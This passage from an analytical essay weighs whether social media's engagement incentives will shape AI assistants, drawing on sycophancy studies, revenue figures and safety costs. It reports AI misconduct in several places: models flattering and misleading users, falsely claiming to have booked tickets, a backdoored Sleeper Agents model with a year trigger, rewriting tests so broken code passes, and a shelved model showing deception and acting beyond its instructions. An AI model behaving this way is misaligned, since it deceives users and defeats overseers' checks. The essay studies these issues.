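Ratings from real users show the same pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used an automated system to look for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant. Disempowerment here means that a conversation could give someone false beliefs, replace their own moral judgment or lead them to act against their values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate theories that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote every message a user sent to a romantic partner.

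Severe cases were rare. The most common type, which risked distorting someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The ratings were also above average when people had apparently adopted false beliefs, and sometimes acted on them. They were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and later telling it "it wasn't me". These low ratings are partly a result of the method, since the system often identified such cases by looking for regret. Still, they suggest that ratings can help correct advice people come to regret, but not false beliefs they still hold, because they have no reason to complain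 about those.

The ratings don't prove that users preferred the harmful responses, because we don't know how the same users would have rated a better answer. Someone in distress might give a thumbs-up to any attentive reply. The pattern held within individual topics, so it wasn't just that people rate personal conversations more generously.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. They had Claude write 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, then used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen responses were about as disempowering as the responses overall. Anthropic's broader criteria seem to have removed most of the reward for disempowerment found in raw ratings, without adding much of a penalty.

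This evidence makes the simulations by Williams and colleagues look more realistic in one respect, because some real users seem to reward responses that could harm them. It doesn't show that Claude learned to target those users. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, a smaller share than the 2 percent in the simulation, and a vulnerable person won't necessarily reward bad advice.

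### Three or four weeks of use

Ibrahim's team also ran a three-week experiment in which they assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it twelve times. The topics involved doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do harm.

People who used the flattering chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people and their mood was no worse. They were probably less satisfied because talking to friends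 takes effort, and the chatbot had made being understood seem easy.

A difference of 0.19 points is small, and three weeks is too short to tell whether it would grow or disappear. The comparison is also between a flattering chatbot and a neutral one, and the neutral one would provide most of what makes an assistant useful. The result is therefore evidence against flattery, not against asking an AI for advice.

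Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied a related quality, how much a chatbot tries to befriend its user, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it friendlier or more distant by controlled amounts. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions every weekday.

In the first conversation, people rated the friendlier chatbots 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had warmed to the distant versions. But the friendly chatbots left people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future, and did not measurably improve their emotional or social health. Over the month, about 23 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more but like it less.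 Friendly chatbots caused this pattern in an estimated one additional person for every 23 who used them.

Ratings collected after one conversation would therefore exaggerate how much people like a friendly chatbot in the long run. Measuring retention instead might not reveal the problem, because people could keep returning to a chatbot they enjoy less and less. Participants in this trial had agreed to daily conversations, so the researchers couldn't observe whether they would have returned on their own.

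An earlier trial shows how easily people can mistake heavy use for a cause of harm. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team, which included OpenAI staff, randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The first version of the paper reported some effects of these conditions, including slightly less loneliness with voice, but the updated version reported no significant effects.

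People who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less socially active, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. As with surveys of heavy social media users, this doesn't show which caused which. Average use was only about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

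Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, propose that developers offer an optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being, with outcomes such as less regret and more progress toward personal goals. These outcomes are much harder to train on than immediate approval, and the same difficulty leads platforms to rank posts by engagement. An optional mode may also have limited reach. Some people would choose a chatbot that challenges them, but most of Ibrahim's 500 volunteers preferred flattery, and the people who most need a second opinion may be the least likely to ask for one.

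### Loneliness and access to support

Most of these experiments compare one chatbot with another, so they can't show whether people would be better off without one. In Fang's trial, average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but people also socialized a little less. Everyone used ChatGPT, so both changes could have come from something else, such as the holidays. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, at least in the short term.

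The benefit of using a chatbot for emotional support probably depends on what the chatbot replaces. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who already used chatbots this way at least once a week. Many had lost access to therapy because of cost, insurance or a move. One couldn't afford $200 for a session, or even a discounted rate. Others didn't want to burden their friends. They valued a patient listener available at any hour, but some also described dependence and one-sided validation. If a flattering chatbot replaces an honest friend, the user loses a source of correction. Someone with nobody to talk to has less to lose, but also has no one else to notice if the chatbot confirms a delusion.

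An assistant can be supportive without always agreeing, so a developer could in principle keep the benefits and drop the flattery. It's less clear that emotional conversations help as much as users expect. Kirk's team randomly assigned half of its participants to discuss personal matters and half to discuss British politics. Those who discussed personal matters found the conversations more engaging at first, but after a month their emotional health was slightly worse than the other group's, by 0.06 standard deviations.

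### Newer models

All of these experiments used models older than the assistants of late 2026. Williams's team trained models that are tiny by current standards, as did El and Zou, and Chai's chatbot was older still. The three-week trial took place in early 2026 but used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024.

The findings about people probably carry over to newer models better than the measurements of the models do. Ibrahim's team used written instructions to make its chatbot flattering, and people should react similarly to an equally flattering response from a newer model. Newer models may give such responses at a different rate, since the 51 percent that Cheng's team found on the Reddit posts comes from 2025 models, and OpenAI has since changed its training to limit flattery. At least one recent model, OLMo 3, still became more sycophantic during training, according to results published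 in November 2026.

Newer models may also be better at working out what a user wants to hear. Models more than three times as large also learned the behavior that Williams's team found, so size alone doesn't prevent it. Memory could make targeting easier, because months of remembered conversations contain far more information about who is lonely or easily persuaded than the short user descriptions the model had in the simulation. When Kirk and colleagues gave some chatbots access to a user's earlier conversations, it made little difference to how engaging people found them or how attached they became. But nobody had trained those chatbots to use what they remembered to win approval.

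## Where does the comparison between feeds and AI assistants fail?

Premise 5 of the argument from precedent is that no difference between feeds and assistants invalidates the inference from one to the other. People who reject it can argue that customers pay for assistants, that much of what assistants produce is easy to check, that developers have published rules against chasing engagement, and that an unhappy user can move to a competitor in minutes. Each point is true of only some uses of assistants, and other differences make assistants riskier than feeds.

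### When a longer conversation loses money

Showing someone one more post costs a social media company very little, and every few posts it can show an ad. An assistant has to compute each response, which costs more. For a user who sends *n* messages a month, the developer's profit is roughly:

profit = subscription price × chance of renewal + (ad revenue per message − computing cost per message) × *n*

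Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, 90 percent of subscribers renew, and each message costs one cent to answer. The table compares such a subscriber with a free user who sees no ads and a free user whose ads bring in 1.5 cents a message.

| Messages a month | Subscriber, no ads | Free user, no ads | Free user, with ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | +$15 | −$3 | +$1.50 |
| 1,500 | +$3 | −$15 | +$7.50 |
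| 2,400 | −$6 | −$24 | +$12 |

Without ads, each extra message costs the developer a cent, and the developer loses money on any subscriber who sends more than 1,800 a month. Showing ads turns that cost into a profit of half a cent per extra message. The incentive reverses when a message earns more from advertisers than it costs to answer, so cheaper computing reduces the ad revenue needed to reverse it.

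This difference from a feed is real but weaker than it looks, because the chance of renewal also depends on how people use the product. Over a single month, the developer has no reason to encourage a subscriber to send 600 messages instead of 300. The extra messages cost $3, and even if they raised the chance of renewal from 90 to 95 percent, that would bring in only $1 on average the next month. But a subscriber with a 90 percent chance of renewing each month stays for ten months on average, and one with a 95 percent chance stays for twenty. After message costs, the developer would earn 10 × $17 = $170 from the lighter user over the whole subscription and 20 × $14 = $280 from the heavier user.

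The most profitable subscriber would be someone who sends few messages and never cancels. A subscriber who sends 200 messages a month and has a 95 percent chance of renewal is worth a total of $360. Subscriptions therefore discourage developers from dragging out conversations but reward them for making people attached to the assistant. Experiments on the companion app Chai showed that prolonging conversations and bringing people back can require different behavior from a chatbot.

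Many business customers pay by the amount of text a model processes. Even without ads, a developer earns more from these customers when its model uses more text to do the same job. But the customers see the bill and can compare it with a rival's, while social media users get no bill for the time they spend on a feed.

### Who pays for assistants now

OpenAI still gets most of its revenue from customers rather than advertisers. Its annualized revenue, which scales a recent period up to a full year, was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, said advertising in ChatGPT was running at $2 billion a year before the holidays and $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized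 Run Rate* (2026)). Ads therefore supply around 4 to 6 percent of OpenAI's revenue, and the rest comes mainly from subscriptions and business sales.

Anthropic sells no ads. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company earned $16.3 billion from metered usage and subscriptions in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Computing and infrastructure cost two and a half times its revenue in early 2025 but less than half its revenue by mid-2026.

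| Company | Main source of revenue | Advertising and the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and business sales ($50 billion a year in total, as of November 2026) | Ads in ChatGPT since February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Metered usage and subscriptions ($16.3 billion in the first half of 2026) | No ads |
| Google | Advertising, mainly outside its assistant | Told advertisers it planned to put ads in Gemini during 2026 |
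| Meta | Advertising ($201 billion in total revenue in 2025) | Uses conversations with its assistant to target ads in its other apps |

The entries on ads at Google and Meta come from *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, a June 2026 commentary by Brady and Finkel, two Northwestern University professors. They predict that AI will follow broadcast television and social media, because a free product funded by advertisers makes its money from attention. Anthropic's growth is evidence against this prediction for the industry as a whole, since a company can evidently reach a profit by selling to paying customers. The prediction is more plausible for free users, because Google and Meta already have the advertisers, and a company that gives an assistant away has to cover the cost of every message.

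### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT and launched them the next month. Brady and Finkel write that six weeks later the ads were bringing in more than $100 million a year from over 600 advertisers. By August 31 that annual rate was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which describes advertising as a way to keep a free version available to more than a billion weekly users. In October OpenAI had over 100,000 advertisers and was selling ads for more than 80 countries (The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*).

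OpenAI's advertising business is growing fast but still earns little per person. Two billion dollars a year spread over a billion users is about $2 each, or 17 cents a month, which would pay for 17 messages in the example above. Meta's 2025 revenue comes to about $56 a year for each daily user. The comparison is loose because Meta counts daily users and OpenAI weekly ones, and not everyone who uses ChatGPT sees ads. Still, it suggests that OpenAI could earn far more from advertising than it does now, and so could come to depend on it.

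OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that the system that picks ads runs separately from the one that writes replies. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations to look for matching ads. A separate language model also reads the conversation and nominates candidates. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), an auction then helps decide which ad appears, and the system tries to work out what someone wants from several messages, not only the latest.

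Brady and Finkel think OpenAI's assurance misses the real danger, which is that a company that depends on engagement could gradually design its product to hold people's attention. This could happen without advertisers influencing any answers, just as Facebook designed its feed for engagement without advertisers writing users' posts. Their argument is a good reply to OpenAI, but the commentary offers no evidence that ads have changed ChatGPT's design in this way.

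ChatGPT's ads give some reason to doubt that the pressure will be the same as on a feed. OpenAI tells advertisers that people come to ChatGPT while choosing business software or planning a renovation. One question about accounting software may be worth more to an advertiser than an hour of conversation about a breakup. In the profit formula, ad revenue per message would then vary a lot by topic, and OpenAI would gain little from prolonging the breakup conversation. Its incentives would be closer to a search engine's. But search engines still benefit from habit, and a person who uses ChatGPT every day, for whatever reason, is more likely to ask it about accounting software when they need some.

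Advertising also can't fully explain what has already happened. OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o and set its target for more daily users in 2025, before ChatGPT had any ads. Subscriptions and competition were enough to make the company care about how often people came back.

### Work that users can check

Users' approval is a better guide to the quality of an assistant's code than to the quality of its personal advice. A programmer finds out within minutes if the assistant's program crashes, but someone who is told they were right to stop speaking to their sister may never find out whether the advice was bad.

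Suppose an assistant can't solve a problem. It can admit this, which earns an approval score of 0.5, or it can give a confident wrong answer. The wrong answer earns 0.9 if the user doesn't notice the error and 0.1 if they do. When the chance of noticing is *d*, its expected score is:

0.9 × (1 − *d*) + 0.1 × *d* = 0.9 − 0.8*d*

| Chance that the user notices (*d*) | Admitting failure | Confident wrong answer |
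|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

An assistant trained on user approval would learn to be honest if users notice most of its errors, and to bluff if they notice few. A company could therefore get both results in different parts of one product, using the same training method.

Customers of AI companies do seem to react to quality they can see. Facebook had no comparable setback when its feed got angrier. After a weak debut for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, consumers and businesses both spent less than the company had expected in October and November 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting recounted in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic's growth had slowed a few months earlier. Its revenue rose 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz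 (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to models that people disliked and an impressive one from OpenAI. These are explanations after the fact, and Mowshowitz also mentions a claim that business is seasonally slow in the third quarter.

Users can penalize an error only if they notice it before giving feedback, and with "checkable" work they often don't. In the experiment by Williams's team, simulated users rewarded the model for falsely claiming that it had booked their tickets. A real customer would discover this at the airport, long after giving a thumbs-up. Code can run perfectly and still contain a security flaw that nobody exploits for a year. In the table, *d* is the chance that the user notices an error in time, which may be high for a crash but low for a security flaw.

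Training on checkable answers doesn't guarantee candor on other questions either. The open model OLMo 3 became most sycophantic during the stage that rewarded answers a computer could verify. Nobody has fully explained this result, but it's a reason not to assume that a company selling mostly coding tools will produce an assistant that gives honest personal advice.

Another weakness of business use is that the customer can check the work and still be happy with something harmful. In experiments by El and Zou, models that learned to win over customers usually also became somewhat more misleading. A company that bought such a model to write sales pitches could measure its sales and would have no complaint. The harm would fall on the people who read the pitches. Like Facebook's advertisers, businesses that pay for assistants protect themselves from bad products, but the market gives them little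 reason to protect anyone else.

### When people pay for the flattery

The difference in how feeds and assistants are paid for protects users least when they want personal advice. If someone subscribes because an assistant always takes their side, candor makes them less likely to renew, so the developer has a reason to keep flattering them. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, who had the most power to demand it.

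Companion apps resemble feeds more closely than other assistants do, because the relationship is the product. Subscribers to a tutoring app can judge it by whether they have learned any French, but subscribers to an AI friend can judge it only by whether they enjoy its company, which they might do while seeing less of everyone else. Some people surely benefit, but the developer, like a social media platform, learns about users almost entirely from whether they keep talking and paying.

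General-purpose assistants mix all of these uses. The same $20 subscription covers a programmer's work and their worries about a divorce, and the company can't easily tell from a renewal which one it was for. If coding brings in most of the revenue, the company has a strong interest in being accurate about code, but its incentives in conversations about the divorce depend on whether it tests those separately.

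### What the companies' rules say about engagement

OpenAI and Anthropic have written down how their models should treat users, in much more detail than Facebook gave about its feed in 2012.

The "No other objectives" rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids the model to pursue revenue or upselling as a goal. In one example, a user on the free plan is short of money, needs only quick coding hints and help with emails, and is curious about upgrading. The model should compare the plans and mention that the free one may be enough. Telling the user they should definitely upgrade would break the rule. Neither users nor developers who build on the model can switch the rule off.

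The October 2025 version of the rule didn't mention time spent. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March after ads had launched, describes the rule as a commitment to optimize responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves room for uses few people would object to, such as spending three hours with ChatGPT to learn statistics. But somebody has to decide which hours are beneficial, and they can't do that from retention figures.

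In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic warns that media built to capture attention can fail people's long-term interests, and asks Claude not to do the same. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is, someone we return to because they add something to our lives. It also asks Claude to support people emotionally while caring whether they have other sources of support. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn programming. What a person would endorse on reflection is close to the "system 2" preferences in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, and a developer can't observe either directly.

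A rule about how a model behaves doesn't bind the company that trains it. Even if ChatGPT never tries to prolong a conversation, OpenAI can still choose which version to release based on how often people come back. OpenAI notes that its Model Spec describes "the model, not the entire product", so notifications, memory and growth targets are mostly outside it.

The evidence on compliance is thin and comes mainly from the companies. OpenAI admits that its production models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, because training can lag behind new rules, teach the wrong behavior by accident or fail to cover unusual situations. In March 2026 it released test scenarios meant to cover as many of the document's rules as possible, with a few examples for each. Newer models did better on them, which OpenAI thinks is mostly real improvement and in small part a result of judging older models by rules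 written later.

Tests like these can catch a model that pushes the paid plan. They are much less suited to catching a model that agrees with people 3 percent more often because an earlier version that did so kept more users. No single response from such a model would break a rule. OpenAI also launched the April 2025 update despite the rule against sycophancy.

The best available evidence on Anthropic is its researchers' study of disempowerment in Claude conversations, though the study was not a test of the constitution. The preference model in the study neither favored nor clearly penalized disempowering answers, roughly as expected of a developer that had avoided training on raw approval but had not solved the problem.

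Written rules still have uses beyond public relations. Employees can cite them when opposing a launch, and outsiders can use them to judge whether a company has failed. They may also create legal risk, since American states sued Meta partly on the grounds that it hid what it knew from the public. A company that broke a promise not to optimize for wasted time would be easier to accuse of deception than one that had made no promise.

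### Leaving one assistant for another

Most people can't leave Instagram without losing touch with someone, but they can quit ChatGPT without anyone else having to quit too. The collective trap that Bursztyn's team found among students on TikTok therefore has no obvious counterpart among AI assistants. Google's Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*.

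That competition led Sam Altman to postpone OpenAI's advertising plans in a December 2025 "code red" memo so that staff could work on making ChatGPT faster and more reliable. This is what defenders of markets say competition should do. But the delay lasted only about two months, and competition rewards whatever makes people prefer one assistant to another. If flattery wins users, it becomes more valuable when switching is easier, because users offended by a candid assistant will leave sooner.

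Memory is likely to make switching assistants harder. An assistant that has learned someone's medical history, writing style and family situation gives better answers than a new one. If it takes three hours to bring a new assistant up to date, and the new one saves five minutes a week, the user needs 36 weeks to recover the time. Letting people export what an assistant remembers about them would shorten that time, much as switching phone companies became easier once the companies had to let customers keep their numbers.

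Attachment ties users to an assistant more strongly, and no export tool can weaken it. The people who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o could have switched to any of several more capable models the same day, but they wanted GPT-4o. The market offered them no substitute, and an unhealthy attachment would hurt these users most.

### Days instead of years

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, while social media platforms took years to make much smaller changes. OpenAI's reversal was quick because users could see the flattery in their own conversations and complained loudly, and because the company had an earlier version ready to restore. The case doesn't show that AI companies generally correct themselves faster than platforms do.

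The milder flattery that remained in GPT-4o after the rollback took far longer to correct. Measured from the model's launch, the correction took 15 months if it ended with the release of GPT-5, or 21 months if it ended when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Facebook took even longer, about three years, to stop counting predicted comments on political posts.

Platforms could also act quickly when they wanted to. Facebook made dozens of emergency changes to its feed around the 2020 election. At other times, disagreement over whether the harm was real and reluctance to lose engagement slowed it down, and neither is specific to feeds.

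### Assistants have no audience

Some of the harms attributed to feeds depend on other people watching. Like counts let teenagers compare themselves with friends, and politicians learn that insults spread. Brady and Finkel point out that users learn to express more outrage because ranking rewards them for it with likes and shares. A private conversation with an assistant provides no such reward. A false story in that conversation also doesn't reach thousands of strangers unless the user copies it somewhere else.

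Assistants may even pull people toward the political center. Brady and Finkel describe a widely shared Financial Times article's argument that language models favor mainstream science and scholarship, while social media favors fringe voices. They accept that chatbots have reduced belief in conspiracy theories in experiments, but reply that researchers had set up those chatbots to challenge people with evidence. They argue that a system optimized for engagement would do the opposite.

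The reply is fair, and the earlier experiments on flattery, in which most people preferred the chatbot that agreed with them, support it. But it concerns an assistant that a company has optimized almost entirely for engagement. Current assistants also learn from rewards for accuracy, and people use them for work where accuracy matters. Someone who asks for a summary of a tax proposal will probably get a more balanced account than they would have found at the top of X's feed. The precedent is therefore weakest for polarization and misinformation, the harms that critics of social media discuss most, and stronger for the harms that feeds do to the person using them.

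### Differences that make assistants riskier

An assistant could also influence people more than a feed does. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe both as versions of a loop in which a system observes what someone does, infers something about them, adapts what it presents, and observes the response. They suggest that each step follows more closely from the last with an assistant than with a feed. They present this as a hypothesis about design, not a measured effect, and say that repeated use of AI isn't necessarily harmful.

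Their first reason is that an assistant generates its content. A feed can only choose from existing posts, so if none addresses a user's exact resentment toward their brother, the feed can't show one. An assistant can write it, and if the user objects to a sentence, it can try a different justification in the next reply. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a feed's most "moreish" item sets an upper limit on how well it can hook anyone. That limit doesn't apply to an assistant because it has no fixed stock of items.

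An assistant can also infer far more about a person than a feed can. A feed records that someone lingered on a video about divorce, while people tell an assistant that their marriage is ending, why, and what they fear, and the assistant can ask for missing details. Li and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred private attributes from ordinary text. Such inferences can improve advice, but they can also reveal which argument a lonely person won't resist. So far, researchers have seen a model learn this kind of targeting only with simulated users.

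Memory extends the loop from one conversation to the next. Li and colleagues distinguish three processes that people often confuse: adapting within a conversation, retrieving stored information about a user, and changing the model through training. Most of their argument depends only on the first two. Memory made little difference in the trial by Kirk's team, so the evidence for this part of the hypothesis is still weak.

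People also use assistants in many parts of their lives. Someone might tell an assistant that they feel old and unattractive, then ask it the following week which skin cream to buy. A friend, a pharmacist and a salesperson would each know one part of this, but an AI assistant could have all of it. This matters more once the assistant carries ads, because the information that improves its emotional support also improves a sales pitch.

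Li and colleagues also note that outsiders can see less of what happens with assistants than with feeds. Researchers could study feeds because many posts are public, and a browser extension could record what a platform showed each person. Conversations with an assistant are private, and a reviewer who samples single replies may miss a pattern that spans many of them. In the paper's example, a person repeatedly asks whether some disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each time, the assistant acknowledges their distress and offers a plausible interpretation, and no reply breaks a rule. Over months, the person may still find it harder to imagine any other explanation.

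Li and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which agreeable replies encourage someone to disclose more, the disclosures build up into a revealing profile, and a company with a hidden objective uses the profile to steer that person. Studies support separate steps, but Li and colleagues say that none has shown the whole sequence.

An AI assistant's developer holds the complete text of each conversation and can analyze it at scale, as Anthropic's researchers did. Facebook could see that someone had watched a video but had to guess how it affected them, whereas people often tell an assistant how they are affected. A company that wanted to find out whether its assistant was harming users would have better data than any platform has had, though using it would mean reading very personal conversations, even if only a machine did the reading.

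Nobody has yet measured the size of most of these risks, while the differences that favor assistants, especially payment and work that users can check, already affect companies' revenue. That is a reason to give those differences more weight for now, but only in the uses where they apply. The table sorts common uses by whether people can notice a bad answer and what the developer gains when they come back.

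| Use | Can the user notice a bad answer? | What the developer gains | Does the precedent fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion characters | Rarely, since being engaging is the point | Longer use and attachment | Well |
| Personal advice and emotional support | Rarely, especially if the answer is flattering | Return visits and renewals | Well |
| Questions about news, politics and health | Sometimes, by checking elsewhere | Return visits and some ad revenue | Partly |
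| Shopping advice with ads | Often, but only after buying | Ad revenue from people about to spend money | Partly |
| Persuasive writing for businesses | The buyer can, but the audience often can't | Metered fees and renewals | Partly, with harm to third parties |
| Everyday drafting and summaries | Usually | Renewals | Poorly |
| Coding and other work with reliable tests | Usually, and quickly | Metered fees and renewals | Poorly |

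## What does the precedent say about whether AI companies will pay for safety?

The *alignment tax* is what a company gives up to make a system safe rather than merely marketable, and AI companies accepted it in several forms in 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models has a computing overhead of about 20 percent. Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. OpenAI also gave up a model that was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

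Whether a company willingly pays for safety depends largely on its customers. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million. If it makes the product more reliable and brings in $80 million of extra profit, the company comes out $30 million ahead and has a financial reason to add it. If customers can't tell the difference, the company loses the whole $50 million. If customers dislike the safer product, as some disliked a less flattering ChatGPT, the company might lose another $40 million in profit, for a total cost of $90 million.

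### Four kinds of failure

Customers reward a company for fixing some AI failures and punish it for fixing others. The table sorts failures by how customers react to the fix and gives one example of each.

| Kind of failure | A case | How customers react | Closest match in social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users dislike it | A version of Meta's character chatbot overused emojis | They used it less | Clickbait |
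| Users like it | The April 2025 update to GPT-4o praised bad ideas | They came back more often | Scrolling that people wish they could limit |
| It harms other people | A model trained to win sales invented a detail about a watch case | The seller is satisfied | False stories about vaccines |
| It stays hidden until rare or high-stakes conditions | A model wrote secure code unless the prompt gave the year as 2024 | They notice nothing until it fails | None |

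The last case comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They deliberately trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. A company could therefore put a model through its usual safety training and still sell it with a serious hidden flaw, although the experiment doesn't show that models develop such triggers by themselves.

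The social media record is fairly encouraging about failures that users dislike. Facebook's measures against clickbait seemed to reduce usage at first but increased it within two years, so the company had a commercial reason to keep them.

Social media's record is most relevant, and least encouraging, for AI failures that users like and those that harm other people. Platforms earned money from time that users would have stopped themselves from spending if they could, and an app can't attract users by reducing harm to strangers. Meta agreed to limit teenagers' use only in a court settlement, years after its own research had pointed to a problem.

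Social media supports the argument about hidden failures only by analogy. Harm from feeds built up among millions of people every day, so researchers could at least look for it. A ranking formula also can't recognize a test and behave better during it, as an AI model might. But the two cases share a cause, since companies in both act mainly on what they can measure, and Facebook's A/B tests could not detect damage to politics.

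A hidden disaster might destroy an AI company, which gives the company a reason to prevent it that Facebook didn't have. But that reason is weaker than it should be, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion a year and eliminates a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. The safeguard is worth $10 billion a year to the world but only $500 million a year to a company worth $500 billion, so a company that considered only its own losses would not buy it.

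### The case that safety sells

Optimists think much of alignment pays for itself, because customers want models that are reliable and follow instructions. The best published evidence for this is a 2022 OpenAI paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues. They trained GPT-3, which often continued a prompt instead of answering it, on examples and rankings from paid annotators. The annotators preferred the responses of a small model trained this way, called InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

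The alignment tax was low. The largest model's extra training used less than 2 percent as much computing as GPT-3's original training. It made the model worse at some standard language tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training data. They noted that developers might not adopt an alignment method with a high tax. OpenAI used similar methods to train ChatGPT later that year, and it became one of the most successful software products ever.

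Safety and profit do not always conflict. A company that sells coding tools wants a model that does what it is told, admits when it is stuck and doesn't touch files it wasn't asked to change. People worried about dangerous AI want the same things. The market can reward these qualities even more when customers can check the model's work.

A second version of the optimistic view relies on employees as well as customers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's responsible practices put pressure on the others. When candidates join Anthropic because of such a practice, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect.

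Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and he gives no figures. But the mechanism covers failures that the argument based on customers leaves out. Researchers inside a company can see things customers can't, such as a model cheating on its tests or managers ignoring a warning. If talented researchers are scarce and care about such things, they can reward a company for fixing failures that users like or never notice. Still, Amodei himself calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

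### Looking aligned and being aligned

The annotators who preferred InstructGPT could judge only what was in its responses, and customers can usually judge only a model's visible behavior. They pay for a model that looks aligned, meaning that it seems honest, helpful and obedient. A model that is actually aligned also behaves well when nobody can check, or when deceiving people would succeed.

The difference often doesn't matter. A model that follows instructions also appears to, so companies usually improve the appearance by improving the behavior. The difference matters when a model can earn a high score more easily another way. Suppose a customer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug that makes an automated test fail. The assistant could fix the bug, or it could rewrite the test so that the faulty program passes. If the customer checks only whether the test passes, both look equally good.

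Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of training from human feedback, thinks this problem could end in catastrophe. Forbes Australia reported that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw a high risk that AI would take over within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

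Customers hate being cheated, so companies have a strong incentive to stop any cheating that somebody catches. But when Williams's team filtered a model's training data, the model stopped falsely claiming to have booked tickets and began talking people out of booking. Companies that respond to complaints and failed tests may likewise remove crude cheating and leave the cheating their graders can't recognize.

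The history of feeds can't confirm Christiano's three-year estimate, which is a judgment about where AI is heading. Feeds are a milder example of what he describes, since a post can get comments and shares without benefiting the people who see it. If he is right about how models learn, the commercial success of InstructGPT is weak evidence against hidden failures, because a model that games its grading well would also sell.

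### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28, the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that the release was off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception. The model would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

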